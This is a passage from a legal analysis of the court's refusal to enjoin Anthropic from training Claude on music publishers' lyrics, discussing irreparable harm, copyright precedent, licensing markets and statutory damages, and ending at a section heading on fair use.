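Silicon Republic's *Anthropic wins against music publishers with rejected injunction* (2025) reports that Anthropic told Lee it could not realistically exclude an "undefined amount of unknown material" from its training data. That is true of songs nobody has identified, since no filter can find them. The argument is much less convincing as a claim about the technology. Anthropic had offered to extend its guardrails to the publishers' entire catalogs, and a guardrail that recognizes lyrics in Claude's answers needs much the same information as a filter that recognizes them in training data.

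Farella Braun + Martel concluded from the ruling that the obstacle was legal definition, not technical difficulty. I think this is mostly right, but it understates the role of cost. Loeb & Loeb report that Lee also worried about placing an undue burden on Anthropic. TechTarget quotes her warning of "unforeseeable costs" if the company had to retrain released models or rebuild the data for models in development.

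The publishers had told her they wanted neither of those things. Her warning is therefore weak evidence of what it would cost to filter data for a model that Anthropic had not yet started to develop. Anthropic's estimate to the Tennessee court was for the publishers' earlier, broader request, and the figure is redacted in the public version of its brief. Anthropic also said in that brief that it would have to repeat the work for each new song or group of songs. That is a fair objection to a constantly changing list, but a fixed cutoff date for each model would address much of it.

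Courts can write precise instructions for searching text when the parties propose specific terms. Magistrate Judge van Keulen did so when the parties disagreed over how Anthropic should search Claude's records for requests involving the publishers' songs. The publishers wanted every conversation that contained both a song's title and the word "lyrics", while Anthropic wanted only those in which the two appeared within five words of each other. She set the distance at 20 words, Music Business Worldwide reported. An order on training data could have defined a match in a similar way.

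### An order for the 500 songs alone

If the publishers had asked Lee to protect only the songs in Exhibit A, they would probably have overcome her objections about scope. She would have known how many songs the order covered, and Anthropic would have known their titles. The order would also have matched the infringement the publishers alleged. Michael Bennett, a data science administrator at the University of Illinois Chicago, told TechTarget that a request of this kind should be "as specific as possible".

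Rule 65(d) would have required Lee to list the songs in the order itself instead of referring to the complaint. She would also have had to say how much of a song counted as a portion, and whether Anthropic would be in contempt if a few copies got past a reasonable filter. Anthropic could have disputed the ownership of individual songs, but a judge can resolve such a dispute, or remove a song from the list, without abandoning the whole order.

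The publishers didn't ask for an order covering only 500 songs for an obvious reason. Anthropic could have removed those songs and kept training on the rest of their catalogs, which would have left the publishers almost no leverage in negotiating a license. But they could have asked for something in between. Their second lawsuit covers more than 20,000 works, which suggests that they can assemble a long list when they need one.

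The scope of the order might not have been enough to defeat the motion by itself. MLex's *Anthropic defeats US preliminary injunction motion from music publishers* (2025) quotes Lee as writing that the undefined relief "casts a long shadow" over the request and that the injunction "may be overbroad". A judge who thinks a plaintiff deserves some protection can narrow the order, as the appeals court told the trial judge to do in *Napster*, where the record companies had already shown that they were entitled to some kind of injunction. Lee found that the publishers had not shown this, because they had failed to prove irreparable harm, so she did not need to narrow the proposed order.

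## The claim of harm to reputation and control

The publishers claimed irreparable harm to their reputation and their licensing business, and Lee took up reputation first. They argued that training on lyrics without permission deprived them of credit, goodwill and control over the songs. They also said it hurt their reputations by leading to unauthorized derivative works, which are new works based on protected ones, such as a song with half its words changed.

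Harm of this kind can justify an injunction. Lee wrote, in a passage that Barry Sookman reproduces, that losing control over a business reputation or losing customers' goodwill "could constitute irreparable harm" if evidence supports it. A court can add up lost sales, but it will struggle to value a damaged reputation. Lee doubted whether training had damaged anyone's reputation.

### Lee's answer

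She began with the publishers' examples. The publishers complained that Claude reproduced lyrics without naming the songwriter or publisher, and that it mixed pieces of their songs with other text in ways no songwriter would have licensed. One such mixture was "The Day the Music Died", Claude's song about Buddy Holly that borrowed from "American Pie", according to theguide.live's *AI firm Anthropic's motion to dismiss slammed by Universal, Concord and ABKCO*.

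Judge Lee observed that the alleged harm to reputation and control "appears largely related to Claude's outputs" and not to training alone, and the stipulation had already dealt with output. The stipulation also covers mixed lyrics because, as Quinn Emanuel notes, the publishers can use its complaint procedure when Claude creates derivative works from their songs.

When Lee dismissed the claim about copyright management information the next day, she pointed out that the publishers acknowledged that Claude sometimes attributes lyrics, according to Loeb & Loeb. That acknowledgment further weakened their complaint about credit.

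The remaining evidence was the declarations of the publishers' witnesses, which Lee found largely repeated one another. The witnesses called unlicensed use "damaging", "harmful" and even "enormously damaging", but none explained how or why training Claude on the songs had hurt or would hurt a publisher or songwriter. Lee accepted that artists value control over their work, but she wanted to know how losing it had harmed them.

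Having shown no specific harm, the publishers could rely only on the loss of control itself. Lee replied that all copyright infringement involves some loss of control, so accepting the argument "on this record" would imply that every copyright plaintiff is automatically entitled to an injunction. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, had already rejected that idea. Anthropic had made the same argument in Tennessee fourteen months earlier.

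### The end of the presumption

For more than twenty years, copyright plaintiffs in California did not need to prove irreparable harm separately. Under *Apple Computer v. Formula International*, a 1984 Ninth Circuit decision, courts presumed such harm once a plaintiff showed a reasonable likelihood of winning its copyright claim. If that rule had still applied, Lee could not have decided the motion so quickly. The strength of the publishers' copyright claim would have mattered to the question of harm, and she would probably have had to predict how the fair use question would be resolved.

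The Supreme Court undermined the rule in a patent case, *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006). MercExchange owned a patent on a method of running an electronic marketplace. It tried to license the patent to eBay, failed to agree on terms and sued. A jury found infringement, but the trial judge refused a permanent injunction, which is an order restraining a party after it has lost on the merits. The judge relied heavily on MercExchange's willingness to license its patents and its lack of commercial use of them. The appeals court reversed, applying a general rule that a patent owner who wins gets an injunction unless the circumstances are exceptional.

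The Supreme Court rejected both approaches because each came close to deciding the remedy by category. A plaintiff seeking a permanent injunction must instead show four things:

1. It has suffered an irreparable injury.
2. Legal remedies such as money damages are inadequate to compensate for that injury.
3. The balance of hardships between the two sides warrants an injunction.
4. An injunction would not disserve the public interest.

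This test closely resembles the *Winter* test for preliminary injunctions. The main difference is that a plaintiff seeking a permanent injunction has already won, so it no longer has to show likely success. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the Court, added that a right to exclude others does not by itself determine the remedy for violating it. He applied the same reasoning to the copyright statute, under which courts "may" grant injunctions, and noted that the Court had repeatedly refused to make them automatic after a finding of infringement.

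Five years later, the Ninth Circuit held in *Perfect 10, Inc. v. Google, Inc.* (2011) that *eBay* had effectively overruled the presumption that a copyright owner with a strong claim would suffer irreparable harm, for preliminary as well as permanent injunctions. Perfect 10, which sold subscriptions to photographs of nude models, had accused Google of helping people see the pictures for free and argued that it was entitled to the presumption. Judge Ikuta's opinion followed *Salinger v. Colting* (2010), in which the federal appeals court in New York had reached the same conclusion in a dispute over an unauthorized sequel to *The Catcher in the Rye*.

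Perfect 10 then had to prove its harm, and it offered more evidence than the publishers did of harm to their reputation. Its founder swore that annual revenue had fallen from nearly $2 million to less than $150,000 and that the company was close to bankruptcy. The court agreed that bankruptcy would be irreparable harm, but it saw too little evidence that Google was the cause. Perfect 10 had never been financially sound, and other search engines led people to the same pictures. The company had also produced no statement from any former subscriber who had stopped paying because the images were free through Google.

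Precedent therefore supports Lee's last step. If an ordinary loss of control were enough, plaintiffs could in effect bring back the old presumption of irreparable harm. The publishers had suggested in Tennessee that they could rely on that presumption, although the appeals court there had also called it inconsistent with modern Supreme Court decisions. Congress could restore it for copyright but has not done so. In 2020 it added a rebuttable presumption of irreparable harm to trademark law.

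### Can training that nobody sees hurt a reputation?

In its Tennessee brief, Anthropic called training a "back-end technological process invisible to the public". This is a strong point, because a reputation depends on what other people believe. In a typical trademark case, customers buy a shoddy imitation and blame the company whose name is on it. The public doesn't see Anthropic's training data, so its use doesn't lead people to think less of a songwriter.

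People can still learn that the training took place, and a fan might assume that a songwriter who dislikes AI had agreed to it for money. But the publishers told the public the opposite by suing, and they offered Lee no evidence that anyone was confused.

Songwriters are a more plausible audience. They sign with a publisher partly to protect their work, and they may decide the publisher is failing if they see a developer using that work without permission. This could happen even if Claude never output any lyrics. Complete Music Update (2024) quotes the publishers' concern for "goodwill with the songwriters they represent". But a publisher may well gain goodwill by suing a well-funded AI company, so the publishers needed to show that songwriters were reacting badly.

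Training can also affect credit before Claude answers anyone. In their amended complaint, the publishers alleged that Anthropic had prepared its data with an algorithm called "Newspaper", which removed more copyright information than other available methods. In October 2025 Lee allowed that claim to proceed, as Loeb & Loeb explain. If a developer removes songwriters' names from lyrics, a model trained on those lyrics may be less able to supply the names later. This makes the complaint about credit more serious than it looked in March, although readers would still encounter the missing credit in Claude's output. Lee decided only that the allegation was plausible enough to continue, which is a much easier standard to meet than proving likely harm.

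### Does the line between input and output hold?

The line between training and output is weak as an account of cause and effect. Claude could write a garbled version of "American Pie" largely because of the text in its training data, so the publishers could argue that training causes the harm and people merely notice it in the output.

The line between training and outputs makes more sense for an injunction, though. Lee had to ask what a ban on training would prevent that the stipulation did not. If Anthropic's guardrails stop Claude from showing users copied or distorted lyrics, those lyrics can do little harm to a songwriter's reputation. If the guardrails fail, the publishers can report the failure and return to court. Farella Braun + Martel conclude that plaintiffs should show harm that comes directly from training, not merely from outputs. That is good advice after this ruling, but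 it goes too far as a general rule. Without a stipulation, or with guardrails that plainly did not work, a plaintiff could reasonably argue that stopping the training was the only reliable way to stop the output.

A guardrail can compare Claude's answer with a known lyric, but it has no text to match when Claude imitates a songwriter's style in new words. Pryor Cashman quotes a 2026 brief in which music trade groups object to songs that do not closely resemble any original but "could not have been generated but for such copying". The groups were arguing about lost income, but the same causal claim could support a complaint about reputation.

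The claim is difficult to support because copyright protects a song's words, not its style. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a case brought by book authors, another judge in Lee's district compared training to the way people read books, remember their themes and style, and later write something new. Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026) describes this comparison. A songwriter may find a machine's imitation embarrassing and still have no copyright claim. Readers are also unlikely to blame the songwriter for a new lyric unless someone puts the songwriter's name on it.

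In October 2026 the owners of 274 songs recorded by Elvis Presley challenged the line in another way when they sued Anthropic. They asked for the destruction of unauthorized copies, including any in "model weights", another name for the parameters. Fox Rothschild's *All Shook Up* (2026) notes that an order covering the weights would be a remarkable remedy. If a court agreed that a model contains copies of lyrics, Anthropic might be infringing just by keeping the model. That would matter a great deal for liability but much less for reputation, because a copy that nobody can read does not change what anyone thinks of the songwriter.

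In March 2026, the publishers tied Claude's training more closely to its output when they asked for summary judgment, a decision without trial. PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026) reports their argument that Anthropic trained Claude so that it could answer requests for lyrics, and that Claude then produced the original lyrics, distorted versions and AI-written substitutes. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) reports Anthropic's reply that users cause any lyric outputs.

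Lee now has to examine the outputs that the stipulation let her set aside in 2025. At a hearing on October 21, she suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, Atkins reported in *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* (2026). The publishers had used this kind of output as an example of harm to their reputations. If it is lawful, they cannot count it as an injury from infringement. Nine days later, Lee was still frustrated by the lack of clear answers about the categories of output in dispute and called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery", Atkins reported in *'I Can't Get An Answer'* (2026).

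### Control as the right to refuse

The publishers' best reply to Lee is that a copyright owner is supposed to be able to refuse a use, whether or not it harms the owner's reputation. If a developer can use a song first and pay later, the owner has lost that choice, and payment does not restore it.

Chief Justice John Roberts made a similar point in *eBay*, in a separate opinion that two other justices joined. Courts had historically granted injunctions in most patent cases, he wrote, because a right to exclude is hard to protect with money, which lets an infringer use the invention against the owner's wishes. The publishers could add that training is unusually hard to reverse, since a developer cannot easily remove one song from a finished model. That would distinguish their case from ordinary infringement and partly answer Lee's worry about automatic injunctions.

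Roberts agreed that this history entitles nobody to an injunction, and he was discussing defendants who had already lost. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four justices, doubted the explanation. He thought money might well be enough when the patented invention is a small component of a product and the owner mainly wants leverage over the price. Anthropic would say that a few hundred songs among trillions of tokens fit this description.

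The publishers' own request also weakens the argument. They were willing to leave released models on the market, and they would have allowed training under a license. Under *eBay*, a court cannot treat willingness to license as conclusive, but it is still evidence that the publishers wanted payment more than refusal. US law also limits control over songs in other ways. Once a songwriter has allowed one recording to go on sale, anyone else may record a cover for a set fee, provided they keep the song's basic melody and character. That rule does not cover copying lyrics as text, so the publishers had a right to refuse here unless training is fair use.

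The argument would have been stronger if songwriters who had refused AI licenses at any price had testified about their reasons. Lee would then have had evidence of a specific choice that Anthropic had overridden, rather than a general statement that artists value control.

### Evidence that might have been enough

After the ruling, the publishers said in a statement printed by Music Business Worldwide that Lee had denied the order on the "narrow grounds" that money could compensate them. The statement leaves out her finding that they had not shown any harm to their reputation from training.

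The plaintiff in *Perfect 10* had no testimony from a lost subscriber, which suggests the kind of evidence the publishers could have brought the judge. A songwriter might have testified that they left a publisher, or refused to renew a contract, because it could not keep lyrics out of Claude's training data. Several such accounts, with dates and correspondence, would have tied a loss of goodwill to training itself. A survey could have tested whether listeners who learned about the training thought the songwriters had approved of it, and whether they thought less of the songwriters as a result.

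The publishers' experts could have run an experiment to test how much harm training on lyrics adds once guardrails are in place. They could have trained two small models on the same data, except that only one received the lyrics, and put the same filter on both. If the model trained on lyrics produced many more distorted verses under real songwriters' names, that would be evidence that the training caused harm the filter did not prevent. Anthropic would have objected that a small model is a poor guide to Claude, and the publishers would still have had to show that ordinary users were likely to see such verses.

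## The claim of harm to the licensing market

The publishers' other claim of irreparable harm was that unlicensed training would hurt their licensing income in two markets. One is the long-established market for lyrics, in which websites and music services pay to display the words of songs. The other is the newer market for training licenses, in which AI developers pay to use works as training input. Lee found no evidence of harm in either market. She also found, as Farella Braun + Martel note, that the publishers had not shown why money could not compensate for any such harm.

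### Lyric sites and other existing licensees

The main lyric aggregators, LyricFind and Musixmatch, sublicense the publishers' lyrics to search engines like Google and sites like Lyrics.com. The publishers also license some large services directly, including Genius, Spotify, Apple Music and YouTube. People use these services to look up the words of a song, find its title from a line they remember, or read a translation, according to Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026). The publishers earn further fees from sheet music, karaoke products, greeting cards and samples.

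Conventus Law, a legal publisher, quotes the music publishers' argument that Anthropic's conduct "reduces demand for licenses for the lyrics" and makes existing licenses harder to renew. This could happen if people got lyrics from Claude instead of licensed sites. The sites would then earn less from advertising and offer the music publishers less when their contracts came up for renewal. But that harm would come from Claude's output, which the stipulation already covered. The music publishers needed to explain how training would hurt a lyric site if Claude did not show anyone the lyrics.

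Lee found that they had not done so. In passages that Barry Sookman reproduces, she wrote that lyric aggregators and websites provide "entirely different services and do not compete with Claude". The publishers had not identified any licensing deal they had lost or been forced to renegotiate on worse terms.

The publishers' evidence was weak from the start. In Tennessee they relied on the economist Michael Smith, who predicted that Claude's answers would lower the market value of lyrics. Anthropic replied that he cited no data or financial reports and did not claim that license fees had fallen since Claude's release. It added that a company making karaoke videos was unlikely to stop paying for a song because an AI developer had trained on it.

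That reply is convincing, but Lee went a little far in calling the services entirely different. Claude can name a song from a half-remembered line or explain a verse without reproducing the lyrics. Guardrails against copying do not prevent this, and someone who gets an answer from Claude may not visit Genius. The publishers could have asked their licensees for traffic figures and compared royalty payments before and after Claude's release. They would also have had to separate Claude's effect from those of other chatbots and Google, which shows licensed lyrics in its search results. If they had done all this, they would have had a figure for lost royalties, which a court can order a defendant to pay.

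The publishers have since renewed their argument about the licensing market with more evidence about Claude's output. In their 2026 motion, they argue that Claude has performed the same services as their licensees and that, if every developer did the same, nobody would need to license lyrics. Anthropic still denies any measurable loss. At the hearing of October 21, 2026, its lawyer Sonal Mehta said that AI had not reduced demand for the lyrics and that the publishers could not point to specific instances of market harm, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, music publishers square off on ‘fair use’ defence*. Anthropic has also cited Universal's statement to investors, reported in Complete Music Update's *Universal Music has shot itself in the foot over AI fair use* (2026), that it saw no sign that AI music was materially reducing its royalty revenue. That statement concerned AI-made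 music in general, so it is weak evidence about lyric licenses, but it makes a claim of urgent financial harm harder to support.

### The fear that free training would become normal

The publishers told Lee that if Anthropic kept using lyrics for training without paying while the case was pending, its conduct would become "entrenched in the AI industry and the public consciousness". They argued that other developers would see a successful rival paying nothing and refuse to pay for licenses too. By the time the publishers won, they would have permanently lost bargaining power.

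A developer that expects to win on fair use has little reason to finish negotiating licenses, which may be why Anthropic did not keep up talks with book publishers. In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, Judge William Alsup described how Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, a former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, in February 2024 to obtain "all the books in the world" with as little legal and business trouble as possible. That spring Turvey sent an email or two to major publishers to ask about licensing books for AI training. Alsup thought Anthropic might have reached agreements if Turvey had continued those conversations.

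The music publishers gave Lee no comparable account of talks about lyrics. She wrote that their declarations did not provide "details or specifics regarding how, if at all," Claude's training had affected their ability to negotiate with other AI developers. The publishers might have strengthened the declarations by naming a developer that broke off talks and explaining why, or by attaching two offers from the same company, the second lower than the first. Confidentiality would not have been a serious obstacle, because courts routinely let parties file such documents under seal.

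The publishers also had trouble showing causation. An injunction would have bound only Anthropic, and Anthropic had pointed out in Tennessee that the publishers had not sued the many other developers that had trained on similar text from the web. Those developers could have kept using lyrics without paying, whatever Lee ordered. Perfect 10's claim against Google had failed partly for the same reason. The publishers could answer that an order against one well-known developer would have encouraged the rest to buy licenses. That is probably true, but the benefit they hoped to get from an injunction does not prove that Anthropic's training caused their weak position.

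Courts have been strict about such claims elsewhere too. Anaconda, which publishes packages of software used in AI, sought a preliminary injunction against Airbus for using its software after a license expired. Anaconda said this use had weakened its negotiating leverage and left its licensing revenue far below expectations. In January 2026, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware refused the injunction in *Airbus SAS v. Anaconda Inc*. He treated the missing revenue as a purely economic injury, which cannot be irreparable under the law of that circuit, and found the claim about leverage too vague to support an order. Anaconda had lost an identifiable customer, whereas the publishers had not shown that they had lost one.

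Lee had a further objection that did not depend on the quality of the declarations. The publishers had urged her to treat the use of copyrighted works in new technology markets "with caution and care". She thought caution favored Anthropic. If training is fair use, the publishers have no right to charge developers for a license. She declined to grant an injunction to protect licensing rights "that have not yet been established".

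### Why a growing market counted against the publishers

To prove that they had a licensing market to lose, the publishers and their supporters had shown that other AI developers were buying training licenses. Lee used that evidence against them, observing that, on the publishers' own account, the market for these licenses "has grown over the course of this lawsuit rather than diminished". Music Business Worldwide took this to refer to deals such as those OpenAI had made with News Corp, the *Financial Times* and the image library Shutterstock.

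She concluded from this growth that any harm to the publishers in this market would be "compensable", because other developers' payments would help a court work out what Anthropic owed.

This left the publishers in a difficult position, because Anthropic could not harm a market for training licenses that did not exist, and if a working market did exist, its prices could be used to calculate the damages. In March 2026, the publishers were still describing the market as "already thriving" while accusing Anthropic of "destroying that market as it is still developing".

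Anthropic's arguments were also inconsistent. In the irreparable harm section of its Tennessee brief, it said that any loss of licensing opportunities was "readily measurable". A few pages later, on fair use, it denied that there was a market for song lyrics as training input for general-purpose models, or that one was likely to develop. Lawyers may argue in the alternative, so this was not improper. But a court that accepted the fair use argument would have had no direct market price for measuring the lost licensing opportunities.

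The publishers could escape the dilemma by arguing that a market can grow and still suffer harm. Suppose developers signed 10 training licenses one year and 20 the next, but would have signed 30 if nobody had been copying for free. The market doubled, but rights holders still lost 10 deals. Lee compared the market at two dates, while the publishers' theory required comparing the actual market with one without unlicensed training. That comparison is much harder. It would have required an economist with evidence about how developers decide whether to pay, and the publishers had the burden of providing it.

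The licenses Lee had in mind also differed from the ones the publishers wanted to sell. A newspaper archive and a song catalog are useful to developers for different reasons, and the price of one does not directly establish the price of the other. This makes the calculation uncertain, but courts regularly estimate the value of things that have no exact equivalent. Lee needed a reason to think the estimate would be so unreliable that the publishers could not wait for it.

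### Prices set in the shadow of free copying

A better objection to the inference is that developers who buy licenses today do not know whether the law requires them to, and this uncertainty affects the prices they will pay.

Suppose a developer would pay $100 to train on a song if it clearly needed permission. It thinks there is a probability *p* that a court will find unlicensed training unlawful, and that it would then owe damages *D*. Leaving aside legal fees and reputation, its expected cost of copying without a license is:

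expected cost = p × D

If *p* is 50% and the damages would equal the ordinary fee of $100, the expected cost is $50, and the developer has no reason to offer more. If a court later ruled against the developer and based damages on this $50 price, it would award only half the proper fee. Developers who anticipated this would expect to owe $50 instead of $100 if they lost, and would lower their next offer to $25.

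Courts can avoid this circularity when they measure a copyright owner's loss by a lost license fee. They ask what a willing buyer would reasonably have paid a willing seller. Because the court has already found the defendant liable by that stage, the judge can assume the hypothetical buyer needed permission. An expert could start with the $50 price, estimate how much legal uncertainty had lowered it, and adjust it upward. The estimate would be rough, but the publishers would not be limited to the discounted price.

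Statutory damages can also raise the price a developer will pay for a license. If the developer risks paying $750 for the song, its expected cost at the same 50% chance is $375. It might then pay more than $100 for a license, provided the song is worth that much to it. If not, it has good reason to leave the song out.

Real contracts can overstate the price of training for other reasons. Besides the right to train, a developer may be paying for a clean, well-organized copy of the material or for permission to display it. The chief executive of Suno, an AI music company that signed a deal with Warner Music Group, called it a partnership that would let Suno build products "that we can't build on our own", according to the Association of American Publishers' *Brief of Amici Curiae AAP, N/MA, STM, and Authors Guild* (2026). Other agreements also settle a lawsuit. Anyone using these contracts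 to value a license for training alone would have to subtract the value of these extras and correct for the legal uncertainty.

The market price is a reasonable starting point for measuring the publishers' loss, but it is a poor measure if a court simply copies it from a contract. The low price would be a stronger argument for an injunction if the publishers could show that nobody could ever estimate the discount, which they did not try to do.

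### When lost bargaining power is irreparable

The publishers' one good precedent was *Disney v. VidAngel* (2017), in which the Ninth Circuit upheld a preliminary injunction partly because of damage to licensing negotiations.

VidAngel streamed films with the sex, violence or swearing filtered out. It bought discs, removed their copy protection and uploaded the films to its own servers. Customers nominally bought a disc for $20 and could sell it back after watching, so a viewing could cost as little as $1. Studios license their films in stages, often promising one distributor an exclusive period before another can offer the same film. VidAngel ignored these arrangements. A Fox executive gave evidence that the service interfered with exclusive periods and with Fox's negotiations.

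VidAngel argued, much as Anthropic did later, that a court could calculate the studios' losses from license fees. The appeals court disagreed, holding that the trial judge could reasonably conclude that money would not easily repair the loss of goodwill, negotiating leverage and license terms other than price. A federal court in California can therefore find irreparable harm even when a company regularly licenses its work, and lost bargaining power can be part of that harm.

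Unlike the publishers, the studios that sued VidAngel could describe particular contracts and explain how VidAngel undercut them. VidAngel's customers were watching unlicensed copies instead of licensed ones, whereas nobody reads Anthropic's training data. The court had also rejected VidAngel's defenses at that stage and found that the studios were likely to win, but Lee had made no such prediction about Anthropic's fair use defense.

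*Fox Broadcasting v. Dish Network* (2014), another Ninth Circuit decision, is closer to the facts of training. Dish, a satellite television company, recorded programs so that its customers could skip the commercials. It also made copies that customers did not watch, to check that the skipping worked. The trial judge thought these internal copies probably infringed Fox's copyright but refused an injunction, and the appeals court agreed. The harm Fox feared came mainly from the service as a whole, and money could compensate Fox for the internal copies. In its Tennessee brief, Anthropic quoted the court's remark that license agreements could be "a starting point or an aid in calculating damages".

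Anthropic also relied on *ABKCO Music v. Sagan* (2022), a decision of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. ABKCO, one of the plaintiffs against Anthropic, was among the music publishers that sued William Sagan and his companies for selling and streaming old concert recordings without proper licenses for the songs. The publishers won on infringement and asked for a permanent injunction. They said the infringement threatened their relationships with existing licensees and weakened their leverage with new ones, almost the same argument that the plaintiffs against Anthropic later made to Lee. The appeals court upheld the refusal of an injunction because the publishers could "be made whole with cash". A jury had awarded them $189,500 for 197 songs, or about $960 each.

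Of the two decisions, only *VidAngel* binds a California judge, but they conflict less than they seem to. In each, the appeals court asked whether the trial judge's decision was reasonable on the evidence and left it in place. Under *VidAngel*, a judge may treat lost leverage as irreparable when there is good evidence of it, but need not do so just because a plaintiff mentions leverage in a declaration.

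The part of *VidAngel* about terms other than price could be the most useful to music publishers in future. A training license can limit which models a developer builds, require it to credit songwriters, or let individual songwriters refuse. Damages replace the fee but cannot impose those conditions on a model that already exists. If the publishers had shown Lee a license with such terms and explained why they mattered more than the fee, she would have had a harder decision.

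The aftermath of *VidAngel* also shows that damages are adequate only if the defendant can pay. VidAngel sought bankruptcy protection in October 2017. A jury later awarded the studios about $62 million, and they eventually settled for $9.9 million, payable over 14 years. Investors valued Anthropic, by contrast, at $380 billion in February 2026.

### What 499 songs would be worth in statutory damages

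Copyright owners who win can claim their actual losses, plus any of the defendant's profits from the infringement that are not already counted in those losses. If they registered their works in time, they can choose statutory damages instead.

Profits would be hard to trace to particular songs. In the earlier filtering example, full copies of 500 songs made up 0.0001% of the training data. If a court divided Claude's revenue in proportion to that share, it would attribute $1,000 of every $1 billion to the songs. The publishers would object, probably rightly, that a song's value to a model does not depend on its length, but they would then need another way to measure that value.

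Statutory damages avoid this problem. The law sets a normal range of $750 to $30,000 per work and allows up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful, meaning that the defendant knew it was infringing or recklessly ignored the possibility. For the 499 works in suit, the totals are as follows:

| Award per song | When it applies | Total for 499 songs |
|---|---|---|
| $750 | Normal minimum | $374,250 |
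| $30,000 | Maximum without willful infringement | $14,970,000 |
| $150,000 | Maximum for willful infringement | $74,850,000 |

A court can award as little as $200 per work if the defendant had no reason to know that it was infringing. Willfulness, which the maximum requires, would be difficult to prove for training alone, because Anthropic can say that it honestly believed in its fair use defense, and another judge in the same district later accepted that defense for books. The maximum is therefore a poor forecast of the actual award, and even it is only about one five-thousandth of Anthropic's valuation.

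In its Tennessee brief, Anthropic cited *F.W. Woolworth v. Contemporary Arts* (1952), in which the Supreme Court explained that statutory damages give copyright owners some compensation when their losses are difficult or impossible to prove. This is a good answer to the complaint that nobody knows what a training license for lyrics is worth, because a jury can choose a figure between $750 and $30,000 without knowing the market price.

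Statutory damages are a less satisfactory answer to the publishers' request, which concerned future training. A plaintiff gets one statutory award per work, however many times the defendant copied it. Anthropic could train five more versions of Claude on "American Pie" before trial, and the song would still count once. A jury might choose a higher figure because of the repeated use, but the publishers would not be entitled to another $750 for each model. They could claim actual losses instead, which do grow with each use, but they would again have to prove what a license was worth.

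The award would also cover only songs that the publishers had sued over and proved they owned. It would not compensate them for the rest of their catalogs, or for worse terms that another developer might offer following Anthropic's example. Anthropic argued that the publishers could sue those developers later if they won this case. They could, but each lawsuit takes years and copyright claims must be filed within three years, so it would be a difficult way to repair the market.

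The publishers can reduce the first of these gaps by listing more songs. At the maximum of $150,000 each, the 20,000-plus works in their second lawsuit would bring them more than $3 billion, the figure in Music Business Worldwide's headline, *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers’ $3B lyrics suit*. *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* (Atkins, 2026) reports that a judge dismissed the claims in that case on November 4, 2026, but allowed the publishers to amend them. If the publishers can revive the claims, the size of the possible award will weaken any later argument that money is inadequate and would give them much of the bargaining power they had hoped to get from an injunction.

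### Licensing deals since the ruling

In January 2024 Anthropic said the publishers had provided no evidence of licensing their songs to other developers of language models. In their March 2026 motion, the publishers still named no such developer as a licensee, but they said they had licensed works for training to several AI companies, including Udio and Klay Vision, which both make music products.

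Udio, whose service generates songs from written descriptions, has signed the most visible series of agreements. The major record labels sued it in June 2024. Universal Music Group settled in October 2025, seven months after Lee's ruling, and Warner Music Group followed in November. Both settlements included licensing deals. Music Business Worldwide's *Judge denies Sony Music bid to add over 30,000 recordings* lists later agreements with Merlin, which negotiates for independent labels, in January 2026 and with the music publisher Kobalt in April.

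In June 2026 the National Music Publishers' Association announced its own deal with Udio. Its president, David Israelite, called it the first industry-wide license with a major AI music company, and the first to value songs and recordings equally for AI training. Equal valuation matters to publishers because they have often earned a smaller share of music income than record labels. Israelite also said Udio had "accepted that it needs permission". But two months earlier, Udio had told the judge in Sony Music's lawsuit that any copying was "quintessential fair use". A company can buy licenses to settle a dispute or obtain better material without believing that the law requires them.

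Music Business Worldwide's *RIAA, NMPA and more file amicus brief backing music publishers against Anthropic* (2026) mentions deals between Klay Vision and all three major label groups, between Kobalt and the audio company ElevenLabs, and between Stability AI and both Universal and Warner. It also lists lyric licensing deals between Musixmatch and the publishing arms of Sony, Universal and Warner. The Musixmatch deals are the closest to the subject of the lawsuit. But Musixmatch is a lyric service that already depended on publishers for its main product, so its licenses are weak evidence of what a company like Anthropic would pay to include the same lyrics among trillions of tokens of other text.

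Developers of general-purpose models have signed many licenses for writing other than lyrics. The Association of American Publishers and three allied groups gave Lee a table of these in March 2026, with entries for Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Most of the licensors are newspapers, magazines and news agencies, and a few are book and journal publishers. The table lists neither Anthropic nor any music publisher. Some of the licenses may be for showing current news in a chatbot's answers rather than for training.

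The groups put the market for AI training datasets at $2.62 billion in 2024 and expected it to reach $18.47 billion by 2034. These figures come from a commercial forecast for training datasets in general, so they do not show how much developers spend on copyright licenses. The groups also warned that a fair use ruling could "eviscerate" the licensing market. They may be right, but an injunction lasting until trial could not have prevented that harm, because it would come from a ruling on what the law allows.

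On balance, the deals strengthen Lee's inference. The publishers had predicted a permanent loss of leverage, but within fifteen months their parent companies and their trade association had sold licenses to an AI company that had previously trained on music without permission. RIAA's *Amicus Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) argues that a "workable market" for music training licenses already exists. That argument helps the publishers on fair use but would hurt them if they sought another preliminary injunction on the same theory.

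The publishers still have a reasonable complaint about language models in particular. Udio negotiated after the labels sued it, so its licenses are better evidence of the value of a strong lawsuit than of what developers will pay voluntarily. None of the agreements named in these filings allows the developer of a general-purpose chatbot to train on song lyrics. Either lyrics are worth too little to those developers to justify negotiating, or the developers expect to keep using them for free. Evidence of the second explanation, from the developers' own emails and budgets, would be the most useful thing the publishers could find in the documents Anthropic has had to hand over since the ruling.

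## What the judge did not decide: fair use, hardship and the public interest

Because the publishers had not shown irreparable harm, Lee did not decide the other three parts of the *Winter* test: whether the publishers were likely to win, the balance of hardships and the public interest. All three depend largely on fair use. If training on lyrics is fair use, the publishers lose their main claim and there is no infringement for the public to have an interest in stopping. If it is not, the hardship to Anthropic of having to stop would count for little.

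### Transformative use or wholesale copying

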